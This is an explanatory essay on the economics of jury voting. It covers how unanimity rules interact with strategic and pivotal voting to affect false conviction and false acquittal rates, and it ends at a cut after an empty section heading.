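# Unanimous Jury Verdicts and False Convictions When Jurors Vote Strategically, Together or in Sequence

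## Why a unanimity rule is expected to protect the innocent

A criminal jury is a group of lay people, traditionally twelve, who hear the evidence and decide whether the defendant is guilty. Under a unanimity rule, the jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty. Lawyers and the public have long regarded this rule as a protection for the innocent, especially for defendants facing the death penalty, because a single unpersuaded juror can block a conviction. From the late 1990s, game theorists disputed this, arguing that jurors who think about when their own vote matters may vote differently under different rules. The traditional argument is still strong, and it can be stated precisely.

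### The two errors and the death penalty

The false conviction rate is the probability that an innocent defendant is convicted, and the false acquittal rate is the probability that a guilty defendant is acquitted. As long as jurors are fallible, no voting rule can bring both rates to zero. If jurors would vote the same way under any rule, requiring more guilty votes to convict lowers the false conviction rate and raises the false acquittal rate, so the choice of rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

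The common law's answer is a maxim associated with the English jurist William Blackstone, that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), Blackstone wrote that English law was so protective of its subjects' lives that a capital conviction needed the "unanimous voice of twenty four of his equals and neighbours". Twelve members of a grand jury of up to twenty-three had to agree to the accusation, and then all twelve trial jurors had to find the defendant guilty, so only the trial jury had to be unanimous. Other rules of the period also favored defendants. Courts sometimes set aside a conviction that went against the evidence and ordered a new trial, but Blackstone knew of no instance in which they had done so after an acquittal.

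Epps challenges the maxim in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). He argues that it became prominent largely because death was once the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history gives no compelling reason to keep it today. He adds that the maxim helps innocent defendants less than people suppose, and might even leave them worse off, once one counts its effects on the whole criminal justice system. His challenge concerns crimes in general. A capital trial is still the kind of case in which the maxim took hold, and an execution can't be undone if the defendant is later found innocent.

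If convicting the innocent deserves a heavier penalty, as the maxim implies, then according to *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* it is natural to require more votes for a conviction, giving up some overall accuracy in exchange for fewer false convictions. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to a unanimity rule, which requires every juror to vote for conviction.

### A rate and a share

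The false conviction rate, which is the share of innocent defendants who are convicted, is easy to confuse with the share of convicted defendants who are innocent. Suppose that juries convict 10% of innocent defendants and 80% of guilty ones. If 500 of 1,000 defendants are innocent, the juries convict 50 innocent people and 400 guilty ones, so about 11% of those convicted are innocent. If only 100 are innocent, the juries convict 10 innocent people and 720 guilty ones, and the share falls to 1.4%. The juries are equally reliable in both cases, and the share differs only because prosecutors brought a different mix of people to trial.

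The best-known figure on wrongful capital convictions comes from *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, in which Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that led to exoneration. This share undercounts the innocent because many prisoners are resentenced to life, and lawyers and courts then give their cases much less attention. The researchers estimate that the chance of exoneration drops to about one eighth of what it was. They calculate that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if all of these prisoners had stayed under threat of execution indefinitely, and they consider even this estimate conservative.

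Comparing voting rules requires knowing the share of innocent defendants who are convicted, and the 4.1% figure does not measure this, despite the article's title. Calculating that share would also require the number of innocent people who were tried for capital crimes and acquitted, which is not in the records of death sentences.

### The basic model

Game theorists study the jury with a deliberately simple model. Feddersen and Pesendorfer, the two economists whose work began the dispute over unanimity, describe it in plain language in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999). There are n jurors, and before the trial the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror then receives a signal, her private reading of the evidence, which points to either guilt or innocence and is correct with probability p, where p is more than one half. In their example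 p is 0.8, so each juror receives a guilty signal 80% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 20% of the time if the defendant is innocent. Once the defendant's true status is fixed, the signals are independent, so one juror's signal carries no information about another's.

Jurors sit through the same trial, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat some of their evidence as private because they bring different expertise to it. A nurse may follow the medical testimony better than the other jurors do, and an accountant may better understand the bank records. The assumption that jurors' private evidence is independent is harder to defend, and the numbers below depend on it.

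All jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and they share a threshold of reasonable doubt, q, the probability of guilt above which they prefer a conviction. The threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a false conviction carries a loss of q, a false acquittal a loss of 1 − q, and a correct verdict no loss. If the probability of guilt is b, the expected loss is (1 − b)q from convicting and b(1 − q) from acquitting, so convicting is better exactly when b is greater than q. If Blackstone's ten-to-one maxim means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then q/(1 − q) = 10, and q is 10/11, or about 0.91.

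How much evidence does it take to cross such a threshold? Starting from even odds, each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by p/(1 − p) and each innocent signal divides them by the same amount. With m guilty signals among n jurors, the odds of guilt are therefore

(p/(1 − p))^(2m − n) to 1.

When p is 0.8, the multiplier is four. If six of the twelve signals are guilty, the odds of guilt are even. If seven are guilty, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, which already exceeds 10/11. If all twelve are guilty, the odds are nearly 17 million to 1.

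The last part of the model is the voting rule, which sets the number k of guilty votes needed to convict. Unanimity means k = n, and in the basic model any smaller number of guilty votes leads to acquittal. (A real jury that splits is usually a hung jury, which reaches no verdict and causes a mistrial and possibly a retrial.) Under simultaneous voting, each juror votes without seeing any other vote. Under sequential voting, the jurors vote in an order, and each sees the votes cast before hers. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) treats the two as ends of a range, in which voting takes place over one or more rounds and several people may vote in the same round. A single round is simultaneous voting, and n rounds with one voter in each are a roll-call vote.

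A juror's strategy gives her probability of voting guilty for each signal she might receive and, if voting is sequential, for each sequence of earlier votes she might see. The simplest strategy is informative voting, in which she votes guilty on a guilty signal and not guilty on an innocent one. A juror deciding the case alone would vote this way whenever her threshold q lies between 1 − p and p, for instance when q is 0.7 and signals are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Strategic voting means choosing the vote that gives the best expected verdict, given how the others vote. A vote is pivotal when changing it would change the verdict. A strategic juror chooses her vote for that case, because her vote has no effect otherwise. Under unanimity, a juror is pivotal only when all the others vote guilty.

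An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each juror, in which no juror can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a symmetric equilibrium, all jurors with the same signal vote guilty with the same probability. Sequential voting may also produce an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later people follow earlier ones and ignore their own signals.

### What informative voting implies

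Suppose now that every juror votes informatively. An innocent defendant faces conviction under unanimity only if all n jurors misread the evidence at once, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. For twelve jurors and p = 0.8, that is 0.2 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 4 in a billion. Under a weaker rule the false conviction rate is the probability that at least k of the n jurors receive the wrong signal, which the binomial formula gives:

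sum over j from k to n of C(n, j)(1 − p)^j p^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j jurors from n. If seven votes are enough, the result is about 0.004. The full range for a jury of twelve, with p = 0.8, runs as follows.

| Guilty votes needed | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 256 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 1 in 1,700 | 7.3% |
| 9 | 1 in 16,000 | 20.5% |
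| 10 | 1 in 221,000 | 44.2% |
| 11 | 1 in 5 million | 72.5% |
| 12 | 1 in 244 million | 93.1% |

Requiring twelve votes instead of eleven divides an innocent defendant's risk of conviction by almost fifty. It also frees about a fifth of all guilty defendants, who would otherwise have been convicted. Under unanimity, a guilty defendant is convicted only if all twelve jurors read the evidence correctly, which has probability p^n, here about 7%. Feddersen made the same point in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), saying that with naive voters, a unanimity rule would let nearly all the guilty go.

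That tradeoff looks bad for jurors who hold to the ten-to-one standard, since seven guilty signals would already satisfy it. But nobody knows p, and the case for unanimity gets stronger as jurors become less accurate. If each is right only 60% of the time, a seven-vote rule convicts about 16% of innocent defendants, while unanimity convicts about 1 in 60,000 but acquits 99.8% of the guilty. On these numbers, someone who distrusts juries and fears executing an innocent person above everything else has good reason to insist on all twelve votes.

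These numbers do not predict actual error rates. With even prior odds and p = 0.8, about one in 17 million people convicted by unanimous juries would be innocent. Gross and colleagues estimate that at least one in 25 people sentenced to death are innocent, even though their guilty verdicts had to be unanimous. The assumption that jurors judge independently is a likely reason for the gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, shared evidence correlates people's judgments even when they never influence one another, and a convincing witness who lies can mislead all twelve jurors. In the extreme case, where all jurors receive the same signal, the false conviction rate is 1 − p, or 20%, however many votes the law requires.

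Agreement among jurors is evidence of guilt only if they could have disagreed. *When Consensus Acquits* contrasts the standard model, in which each additional guilty vote makes guilt more likely, with the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. The Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him. This rule makes sense if outside pressure may have swayed every judge, because judges under such pressure would all vote to convict whether or not the defendant was guilty.

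The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors vote independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a majority is right about 90% of the time in a jury of three and about 99% of the time in a jury of eleven. Other rules can do as well in large juries if the share of votes they require to convict lies between the share of jurors who would vote to convict an innocent defendant and the share who would vote to convict a guilty one. In this example, those shares are 20% and 80%. Unanimity requires 100%, so under informative voting a very large jury would acquit almost everyone. Condorcet's theorem supports majority rule on grounds of accuracy, but it doesn't weaken the claim that unanimity is safest for the innocent.

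That claim depends on few of the model's assumptions. Whether jurors are good or bad, independent or not, any set of votes that convicts when twelve are needed also convicts when seven are needed, but not the reverse. So a stricter rule never convicts an innocent person whom a laxer one would have acquitted on the same votes. Correlated evidence can eliminate this benefit, as in the case of the single shared signal, but it cannot make the stricter rule convict more innocent people on the same votes.

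Comparing a unanimity rule with a majority rule on the same votes assumes that the rule doesn't change how jurors vote. A juror who reads the evidence as pointing to innocence votes not guilty whether a conviction takes seven votes or twelve. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, observes that the belief in unanimity as a protection for the innocent depends largely on jurors voting nonstrategically, on their impression of the trial evidence. A juror who votes this way doesn't consider how many other guilty votes a conviction would take, or what she could infer from those votes about the evidence the others had seen.

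## Why a juror may vote guilty against her own evidence

Suppose one juror on a jury of twelve draws that inference. Her own signal points to innocence, and her vote is pivotal only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are voting informatively, all eleven received guilty signals, while she has only one innocent signal, which is no more reliable than any of theirs.

A strategic juror chooses the vote that would be better in the rare case that all the others vote guilty, because her vote affects the verdict only then. She doesn't need to believe that they will, since voting is simultaneous and her own evidence suggests that they probably won't. Feddersen, in Kellogg Insight, described such a juror as delegating the decision to the group because her own information is limited.

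### A jury of three

Suppose there are three jurors, each juror's signal is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and the threshold of reasonable doubt is 0.6. In 1,000 trials, half of them of guilty defendants, a juror receives an innocent signal in 500, 400 with an innocent defendant and 100 with a guilty one. Her own evidence therefore makes guilt 20% likely, and she would acquit if she were deciding alone.

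The other two jurors both receive guilty signals in 64 of those 100 guilty cases (0.8 × 0.8) and in 16 of the 400 innocent ones (0.2 × 0.2). Her vote affects the verdict only in these 80 trials, because in the other 420 somebody else votes not guilty. Of the 80 defendants, 64 are guilty. That is 80%, which is above her threshold, so she votes guilty. The loss is 0.6 for a false conviction and 0.4 for a false acquittal, so the total loss over those 80 trials is 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 if she votes guilty and 64 × 0.4 = 25.6 if she votes not guilty.

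### When informative voting fails

With even prior odds and k guilty signals among n, the basic model's odds formula corresponds to this probability of guilt:

β(k, n) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(2k − n)].

When the prior probability of guilt is π instead of one half, (1 − π)/π multiplies the term ((1 − p)/p)^(2k − n). Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 2 Notes*, works through this more general version. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal faces n − 1 guilty signals and one innocent one, so she departs from informative voting when β(n − 1, n) > q. With even prior odds, this is the same as

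(p/(1 − p))^(n − 2) > q/(1 − q).

As jurors are added, the left side grows without limit, because p/(1 − p) is greater than one, while the right side stays fixed. So for any accuracy above one half and any threshold below certainty, informative voting fails once the jury is large enough. A lower prior probability of guilt raises the jury size at which this happens but doesn't prevent it.

That size is often small. *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, by Çelebi and Penczynski, lists older versions of Blackstone's maxim. The English judge Fortescue, in the fifteenth century, set the ratio at twenty guilty people freed for each innocent one punished, and Maimonides, in the twelfth, set it at a thousand. If each ratio measures how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal, and the other jurors vote informatively, the smallest jury in which a juror with an innocent signal would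 vote guilty is as follows.

| Standard | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone, 10 to 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Fortescue, 20 to 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Maimonides, 1,000 to 1 | 20 | 11 | 7 |

A jury of twelve is large enough in every case except Maimonides' standard with p = 0.6. In that case, informative voting fails for the opposite reason, because a juror would vote not guilty even with a guilty signal. Twelve guilty signals raise the odds of guilt to only about 130 to 1, and she requires 1,000 to 1.

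Informative voting is an equilibrium under unanimity only if n guilty signals are enough to convict but n − 1 guilty signals and one innocent signal are not. Gitmez calls this a very demanding condition. For twelve jurors with p = 0.8, it holds only if they regard a false conviction as between one million and 17 million times as bad as a false acquittal. With p = 0.6, the range is about 58 to 130, which a cautious juror could plausibly fall into, so the argument that jurors vote guilty against their own evidence is weakest when jurors are least accurate.

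Even without a unanimity rule, strategic jurors start to discount their innocent signals as soon as the law requires more guilty votes than the number of guilty signals they would need to convict. With twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and Blackstone's ratio, seven guilty signals are enough to justify a conviction. If the law also requires seven votes, a pivotal juror knows that the others hold six guilty signals and five innocent ones. A guilty signal of her own makes the odds of guilt 16 to 1 and an innocent one makes them 1 to 1, so she does best to follow her signal. If the law requires eight votes, she is pivotal when the others hold seven guilty signals and four innocent ones. If her own signal is innocent, the odds are still 16 to 1, so she votes guilty.

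### Why they cannot all do it

If every juror reasoned only this far, all of them would vote guilty whatever their signal, and the jury would convict everyone. But then a guilty vote would carry no information. In the jury of three, our juror would be pivotal in every trial and would learn nothing from it. With an innocent signal, she would again put the probability of guilt at 20% and vote not guilty.

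*Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) describes the resulting cycle. If a juror expects the others to ignore their signals, she should follow her own. If she expects them to follow their signals, she should always vote guilty. If she expects them always to vote guilty, she should go back to following her signal.

The symmetric equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and jurors with innocent signals sometimes do, just often enough that a pivotal juror with an innocent signal puts the probability of guilt at exactly q and is indifferent between the two votes. In the jury of three, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty about 18% of the time. A juror then votes guilty about 84% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 34% of the time if the defendant is innocent. Guilty votes from the other two jurors multiply the odds of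 guilt by six, and the pivotal juror's own innocent signal divides them by four, which leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.6.

There is always another equilibrium, in which every juror votes not guilty whatever the evidence. No juror is then pivotal, so none can gain by changing her vote. Game theorists usually set this equilibrium aside as uninteresting and unrealistic.

### Where the argument came from

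Pivotal reasoning entered the study of juries through work on majority rule. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, noticed that proofs of Condorcet's theorem assume sincere voting, in which each person votes as she would if she were deciding alone. They showed that sincere voting need not be rational even when everyone wants the same outcome.

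Under majority rule in the basic model, a pivotal juror can follow her own signal, because the others have split evenly and their signals cancel. But the signals cancel only if guilty and innocent signals are equally strong. Suppose that guilty defendants produce a guilty signal 90% of the time, that innocent defendants produce an innocent signal only 60% of the time, and that jurors convict if guilt is more likely than not. A juror deciding alone would follow her signal. In a jury of three under majority rule, she is pivotal when the other two have split. That split is evidence of innocence, because guilty defendants rarely produce an innocent signal, which makes it stronger evidence than a guilty one. Even with a guilty signal of her own, she would put guilt at about 46% and vote not guilty. Not every change to the model has this effect. Meirowitz and Acharya (2015), in *Sincere Voting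 in Large Elections*, add voters who receive no evidence either way, and find that in a large enough electorate the voters who do have evidence vote sincerely.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to unanimity in 1998. Under a unanimity rule, a juror is pivotal only when all the others vote guilty, so their votes can't cancel each other out.

Economists already knew the same mistake from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field whose value is uncertain but would be the same to all of them, the winner tends to be the company that overestimated the value most. A company that ignores this when bidding pays too much. A careful company bids as if it had already learned that its estimate was the highest, just as a strategic juror votes as if she had already learned that all the others voted guilty.

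*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) treats the two problems with the same mathematics and concludes that whether unanimity creates the difficulty depends on how informative the strongest signs of innocence can be. In the basic model, a juror's strongest possible sign of innocence is one ordinary innocent signal, which eleven guilty signals easily outweigh.

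### Why strategic voting can be good for the jurors

Voting strategically need not leave jurors worse off. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when all the players in a game have the same goal, the set of strategies that serves the goal best is always an equilibrium. If one juror could do better by departing from that set, every juror would do better, because they all share the same payoff, and so the set would not have been the best. Therefore, under any given voting rule, some equilibrium is at least as good for the jurors as informative voting.

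In the jury of three, informative voting under unanimity produces a loss of 100 units per 1,000 trials. The jurors do best if one of them always votes guilty and the other two follow their signals, which reduces the loss to 84. This is an equilibrium, as the theorem requires, though not a symmetric one. In the symmetric equilibrium the loss is about 95, also less than under informative voting.

But the jurors' shared goal is to minimize the two errors together, weighted by q, and an innocent defendant cares about only one of them. Jurors who vote informatively convict four of the 500 innocent defendants, while jurors in either of these equilibria convict about 20. They accept the increase because they also convict more of the guilty. McLennan's theorem also doesn't guarantee that jurors will find a good equilibrium, since it is also an equilibrium for everybody always to acquit. The theorem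 compares ways of voting under one rule, so it doesn't show which rule is best.

### Do real jurors think like this?

Howard Margolis, at the University of Chicago, objected to this whole line of work. In *Pivotal Voting* (2001), he argued that Austen-Smith and Banks's result requires conditions that are unlikely ever to occur. In *Game Theory and Juries* (2001), he said that a quirk in the mathematical analysis produced the claim that easier convictions would make false ones rarer. He was blunter about the related models of elections, remarking in *Pivotal voting and the emperor's new clothes* (2002) that sufficiently implausible assumptions can prove any result. The calculation for three jurors is correct given its assumptions, so the useful question is whether real jurors resemble those in the model.

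*When Should Political Scientists Use the Self-Confirming Equilibrium Concept?* (Lupia, Levine and Zharinova, 2008) gives reasons to doubt that a juror would vote guilty against her own evidence. It draws on work by the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, who found that jurors make sense of a trial by assembling the evidence into a story. Many jurors built only one story and were surprised to learn that others were possible. Such a juror takes her own reading for the truth and assumes that everyone else saw the same thing. She doesn't reason that if her vote is pivotal, the others must have seen evidence of guilt. She votes according to her own evidence, and if all the jurors are like her, unanimity protects the innocent as the traditional argument holds.

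Her beliefs are wrong, but she observes nothing that contradicts them. Lupia and colleagues therefore use a weaker kind of equilibrium, the self-confirming equilibrium. It requires only that each person's strategy be best given her own beliefs, and that those beliefs fit what she observes.

People may also fail at this reasoning more systematically. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who correctly predict how often others will act in a certain way but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Such people suffer the winner's curse in auctions. The 2002 version of the paper extends the model to naive voting on juries. A juror who saw no connection between the others' votes and their evidence would learn nothing from being pivotal, and would vote according to her own signal.

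*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) proposes that people overlook what being pivotal implies when they have to imagine it, but draw the right conclusion when they have seen the earlier votes. If so, real jurors may vote differently in a roll call than in a simultaneous ballot, even where perfectly strategic jurors would not.

In reply, Feddersen conceded to Kellogg Insight that the model is abstract mathematics, not a claim about how people actually reason. It shows only that a unanimity rule gives jurors an incentive to vote in a certain way. Other theorists defend such models on the ground that people often act as if they had done the calculation. Roger Myerson took a strong version of this view in a 2006 exchange about the American Revolution, describing the players as "intelligent enough to understand anything that we game theorists can understand". Lupia and colleagues accept that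 this may be true of professional politicians, who have long experience of one another, but not of jurors, who are in unfamiliar surroundings and get little feedback. This distinction seems right, because jurors seldom find out whether the verdict was correct and so can keep using a bad rule for voting.

Still, the reasoning may be easier than it looks in the formulas. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude from their experiments that people find it easier to think about being pivotal than about winning an auction. In their game, where red stands for guilty and blue for innocent, one player explained a red vote this way: "if anyone else takes blue it'll be blue anyway". The player gives only half of the argument, that a guilty vote does no harm if somebody else acquits, and doesn't mention what unanimous red votes would reveal about the others' evidence, but still reaches the same vote as the full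 argument would.

Strategic voting seriously endangers innocent defendants only when many jurors discount their innocent signals. Suppose that one juror reasons about being pivotal and the other eleven vote their signals. She always votes guilty, which leaves the verdict to the others. With p = 0.8, the false conviction rate rises from 1 in 244 million to 1 in 49 million, which is still negligible.

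## How often a unanimous jury convicts the innocent when jurors vote strategically

An innocent defendant is far more likely to be convicted if all twelve jurors vote strategically and each expects the others to do the same. If signals are right 80% of the time and the threshold of reasonable doubt is 0.9, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts about 7 in 1,000 innocent defendants, compared with 1 in 244 million under informative voting. It still acquits about 65% of the guilty. Both error rates are much lower if eight votes are enough to convict. These figures use the model in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), the first study of how strategic voting affects a unanimity rule.

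### Solving for the equilibrium

Take the basic model with even prior odds and simultaneous voting, and let σ be the probability that a juror with an innocent signal votes guilty in the symmetric equilibrium. Because jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, a juror's overall chance of voting guilty is

g = p + (1 − p)σ if the defendant is guilty, and

h = (1 − p) + pσ if the defendant is innocent.

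Each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by g/h. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal combines n − 1 guilty votes with her own signal, which divides the odds by p/(1 − p). She is willing to vote either way only if the result is exactly at her threshold:

(g/h)^(n − 1) × (1 − p)/p = q/(1 − q).

A juror with a guilty signal learns the same thing from being pivotal but has stronger evidence of guilt, so she strictly prefers to vote guilty.

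To solve for σ, let f = (1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp). The condition then becomes h/g = f^(1/(n − 1)). Writing r for this ratio gives

σ = [pr − (1 − p)] / [p − (1 − p)r],

g = (2p − 1) / [p − (1 − p)r], and h = rg.

The false conviction rate is h^n, the chance that all n jurors vote guilty when the defendant is innocent. The false acquittal rate is 1 − g^n.

For twelve jurors with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, f is 1/36 and r is about 0.72. Jurors with innocent signals vote guilty about 58% of the time. Each juror votes guilty with probability 0.92 if the defendant is guilty and 0.66 if innocent. Raising these probabilities to the twelfth power gives a 35% chance of convicting a guilty defendant and a 0.69% chance of convicting an innocent one.

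The solution requires the threshold q to be above 1 − p, so that a juror deciding alone would acquit on an innocent signal. It also requires that informative voting not be an equilibrium, because otherwise the formula gives a negative σ. When both conditions hold, the solution is the only symmetric equilibrium in which votes depend on the evidence.

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, show that the error rates can be the same without any juror voting at random. They replace the single innocent signal with a continuous range of signals that are all equally strong evidence of innocence. Jurors whose signals fall in one part of the range vote guilty, and those whose signals fall in the other part vote not guilty. In the example, 58% of the range would lead to guilty votes.

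### What a unanimous conviction proves

With even prior odds, the odds that a convicted defendant is innocent are h^n to g^n. Since h/g = f^(1/(n − 1)), this simplifies to

f^(n/(n − 1)) to 1.

As the jury grows, the exponent falls toward one and the odds of innocence rise toward f. For p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, these odds are about 1 to 50 with twelve jurors and approach 1 to 36 as more jurors are added. If the same twelve jurors voted informatively, the odds would be 1 to 17 million.

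The verdict of a larger jury doesn't reflect the extra evidence its jurors hold. In a very large jury, jurors with innocent signals nearly always vote guilty, so a single guilty vote is very weak evidence of guilt. The last vote therefore adds almost nothing to what a pivotal juror already knows from the others' votes. If she has an innocent signal, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly q. Setting her signal aside multiplies the odds of guilt by p/(1 − p), which gives odds of 1/f. The odds of guilt after a unanimous conviction are therefore only about 1/f, however many jurors agreed.

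Asymmetric equilibria can do somewhat better, but they face a similar limit. Suppose at least one juror sometimes votes not guilty on an innocent signal. This is her best choice only if the probability of guilt when she is pivotal is at most q. Replacing her innocent signal with a guilty one multiplies the odds of guilt by at most (p/(1 − p))^2. If no juror votes this way, a conviction is no evidence of guilt. So in every equilibrium that can produce a conviction, the odds that a convicted defendant is innocent are at least f(1 − p)/p. In the example, at least one in 145 convicted defendants is innocent, whatever the size of the jury.

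### Very large juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that under unanimity, the probabilities of convicting an innocent defendant and of acquitting a guilty one both approach limits above zero as the jury grows. Under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, both probabilities go to zero. A large enough jury therefore makes both errors more often under unanimity than under any such rule.

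As a unanimous jury grows, the probability of a false conviction approaches f^(p/(2p − 1)) and the probability of a false acquittal approaches 1 − f^((1 − p)/(2p − 1)). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, these limits are about 22.7% and 47%. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a very large unanimous jury reaches the right verdict about 65% of the time, compared with 70% for one juror deciding alone.

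Other rules do better because jurors can adjust their votes to the rule. If conviction takes two thirds of the votes, then in equilibrium a juror's chance of voting guilty is below two thirds when the defendant is innocent and above two thirds when the defendant is guilty. In a large jury, the actual share of guilty votes is almost certain to be close to that chance, so the verdict is almost certain to be right. This reasoning doesn't apply to unanimity, because the required share is 100% and a juror's chance of voting guilty can't be higher than that.

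### Twelve jurors under different rules

The results for very large juries don't settle what happens with twelve jurors. For rules short of unanimity, a pivotal juror also has to take account of the n − k others who voted not guilty. Only jurors with innocent signals ever vote that way, so each of those votes divides the odds of guilt by p/(1 − p). The ratio r becomes

r = [((1 − q)/q) × ((1 − p)/p)^(n − k + 1)]^(1/(k − 1)),

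and the formulas for σ, g and h stay the same. The error rates then come from the binomial formula, with h and g as the chances of a guilty vote. For twelve jurors with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, an example that Feddersen and Pesendorfer use, the results are as follows.

| Guilty votes needed | Guilty votes among jurors with innocent signals | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
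| 7 | 0% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 2% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 14% | 0.25% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.45% | 24.5% |
| 11 | 42% | 0.67% | 41.1% |
| 12 | 58% | 0.69% | 65.5% |

Raising the number of votes required to convict from seven to eight makes innocent defendants safer, in line with the traditional argument, because jurors hardly change how they vote. Beyond eight, each additional required vote makes jurors so much more willing to vote guilty that the false conviction rate rises. Juries that must be unanimous convict about six times as many innocent defendants as juries under the eight-vote rule, and free about ten times as many guilty ones.

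Jurors would also prefer a rule that requires fewer votes. The basic model assigns a loss of 0.9 to a false conviction and 0.1 to a false acquittal. On that scale, the total loss per 1,000 trials is about 36 under unanimity and 2.7 under a seven-vote rule. Acquitting every defendant without a trial would give a loss of 50.

These figures assume that half of all defendants are guilty. Under unanimity, innocent defendants are more likely to be convicted if prosecutors mostly charge guilty people and jurors know it. If 80% of defendants are guilty and nothing else changes, jurors need less evidence to reach their threshold, so those with innocent signals vote guilty more often. The false conviction rate under unanimity then rises from 0.69% to 4.5%. Under the seven-vote rule, jurors still follow their signals, and the rate stays at 0.39%.

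The share of convicted defendants who are innocent rises only from 2.0% to 2.2% under unanimity. Strategic jurors vote guilty just often enough to bring a pivotal juror back to the same threshold, which keeps the share nearly constant. The risk to each innocent defendant could therefore increase greatly while this share stays steady.

### Where unanimity still protects the innocent

Later authors sometimes overstate the result, since requiring unanimity does reduce false convictions for some small juries even when jurors vote strategically. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020), for example, describes the result as showing that unanimity brings no reduction when jurors vote strategically. A jury of three with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 is a counterexample. In the symmetric equilibrium under unanimity, it convicts about 4.0% of innocent defendants. That is five times the rate under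 informative voting, but well below the 10.4% under majority rule, where jurors follow their signals.

This advantage disappears quickly as jurors are added. With the same p and q, five-person juries convict 6.0% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 5.8% under majority rule. Twelve-person juries convict 7.9% under unanimity and 0.4% under a seven-vote rule. At this lower threshold, requiring even an eighth vote raises the false conviction rate from 0.39% to 0.73%.

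Unanimity can still protect the innocent in a twelve-person jury when the evidence is weak. Suppose the jurors vote strategically, the threshold is 0.9, and signals are right only 60% of the time. It then takes nine guilty signals to justify a conviction. A nine-vote rule convicts 1.5% of innocent defendants and acquits 77% of guilty ones. Unanimity convicts under 0.1% of innocent defendants, a smaller share than any other rule requiring seven or more votes, but it acquits 98.5% of guilty ones. Someone who distrusts jurors' judgment and cares only about the innocent could still favor unanimity in this case.

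Duggan and Martinelli prove a result that holds for every jury size. For thresholds between 1 − p and p, the ratio of the false conviction rate to the rate at which guilty defendants are convicted is higher under unanimity than under any other rule requiring more than a bare majority. If defendants are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, a larger share of the people convicted under unanimity are therefore innocent. In their introduction, they describe the result as a higher probability of convicting an innocent defendant, but that doesn't follow, because unanimity also convicts fewer guilty people, which can raise the share of innocent people among the convicted even while the false conviction rate falls.

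For example, when a jury of five has p = 0.6 and q = 0.59, 28% of the defendants it convicts under unanimity are innocent, compared with 21% under a four-vote rule. But the jury convicts 8.5% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 9.5% under the four-vote rule. A conviction is therefore weaker evidence of guilt under unanimity, even though an innocent defendant is slightly less likely to be convicted.

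### How close jurors must be to equilibrium

Even where the reversal holds in equilibrium, it depends on jurors heavily discounting their innocent signals. In the earlier example with twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty 58% of the time in equilibrium. If they did so only about 29% of the time, a unanimous jury would convict about 1 in 25,000 innocent defendants. The false conviction rate is so sensitive because it is the twelfth power of the probability that a single juror votes to convict an innocent defendant. Unanimity convicts more innocent defendants than a seven-vote rule with informative voting only if jurors with innocent signals vote guilty more than about 54% of the time.

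There is some reason to doubt that jurors would settle near 58%. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* cites a companion paper by the same economists, which finds that the bad outcome under unanimity depends on unstable equilibria. An equilibrium is unstable if a small departure from it leads players further away instead of back. If the equilibrium here is unstable, it is a poor forecast of what juries do. That wouldn't mean jurors vote informatively, because informative voting isn't an equilibrium for this jury. The calculations show how much harm strategic voting can do under unanimity, but the harm in practice depends on how jurors vote.

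### Larger juries and less demanding rules

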